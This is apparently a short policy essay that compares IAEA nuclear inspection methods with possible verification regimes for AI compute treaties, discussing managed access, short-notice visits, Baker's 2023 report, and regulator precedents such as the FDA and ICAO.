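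Some of the IAEA's inspection methods transfer to AI compute better than others. Managed access, which lets a host protect secrets during an inspection, would suit AI companies, which have secrets of their own. Short-notice visits work when hiding something takes longer than the notice period. Racks of chips meet that condition, but an operator could stop a forbidden program in seconds, so inspectors would also need records of what had been running. Environmental sampling does not transfer, because computation leaves no particles behind.

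*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concentrates on AI development that uses thousands of chips. According to Hatz, Baker thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear verification has already handled, provided they focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. This is plausible for the largest training runs but not for small experiments, which can run on a few unmonitored chips.

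Horowitz and Kahn would draw on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization instead of nuclear inspectorates. These bodies are good precedents for testing products and agreeing on common standards, but they have little experience of searching for something a government is trying to hide. Nuclear inspectors' methods remain more useful to adapt for that task.
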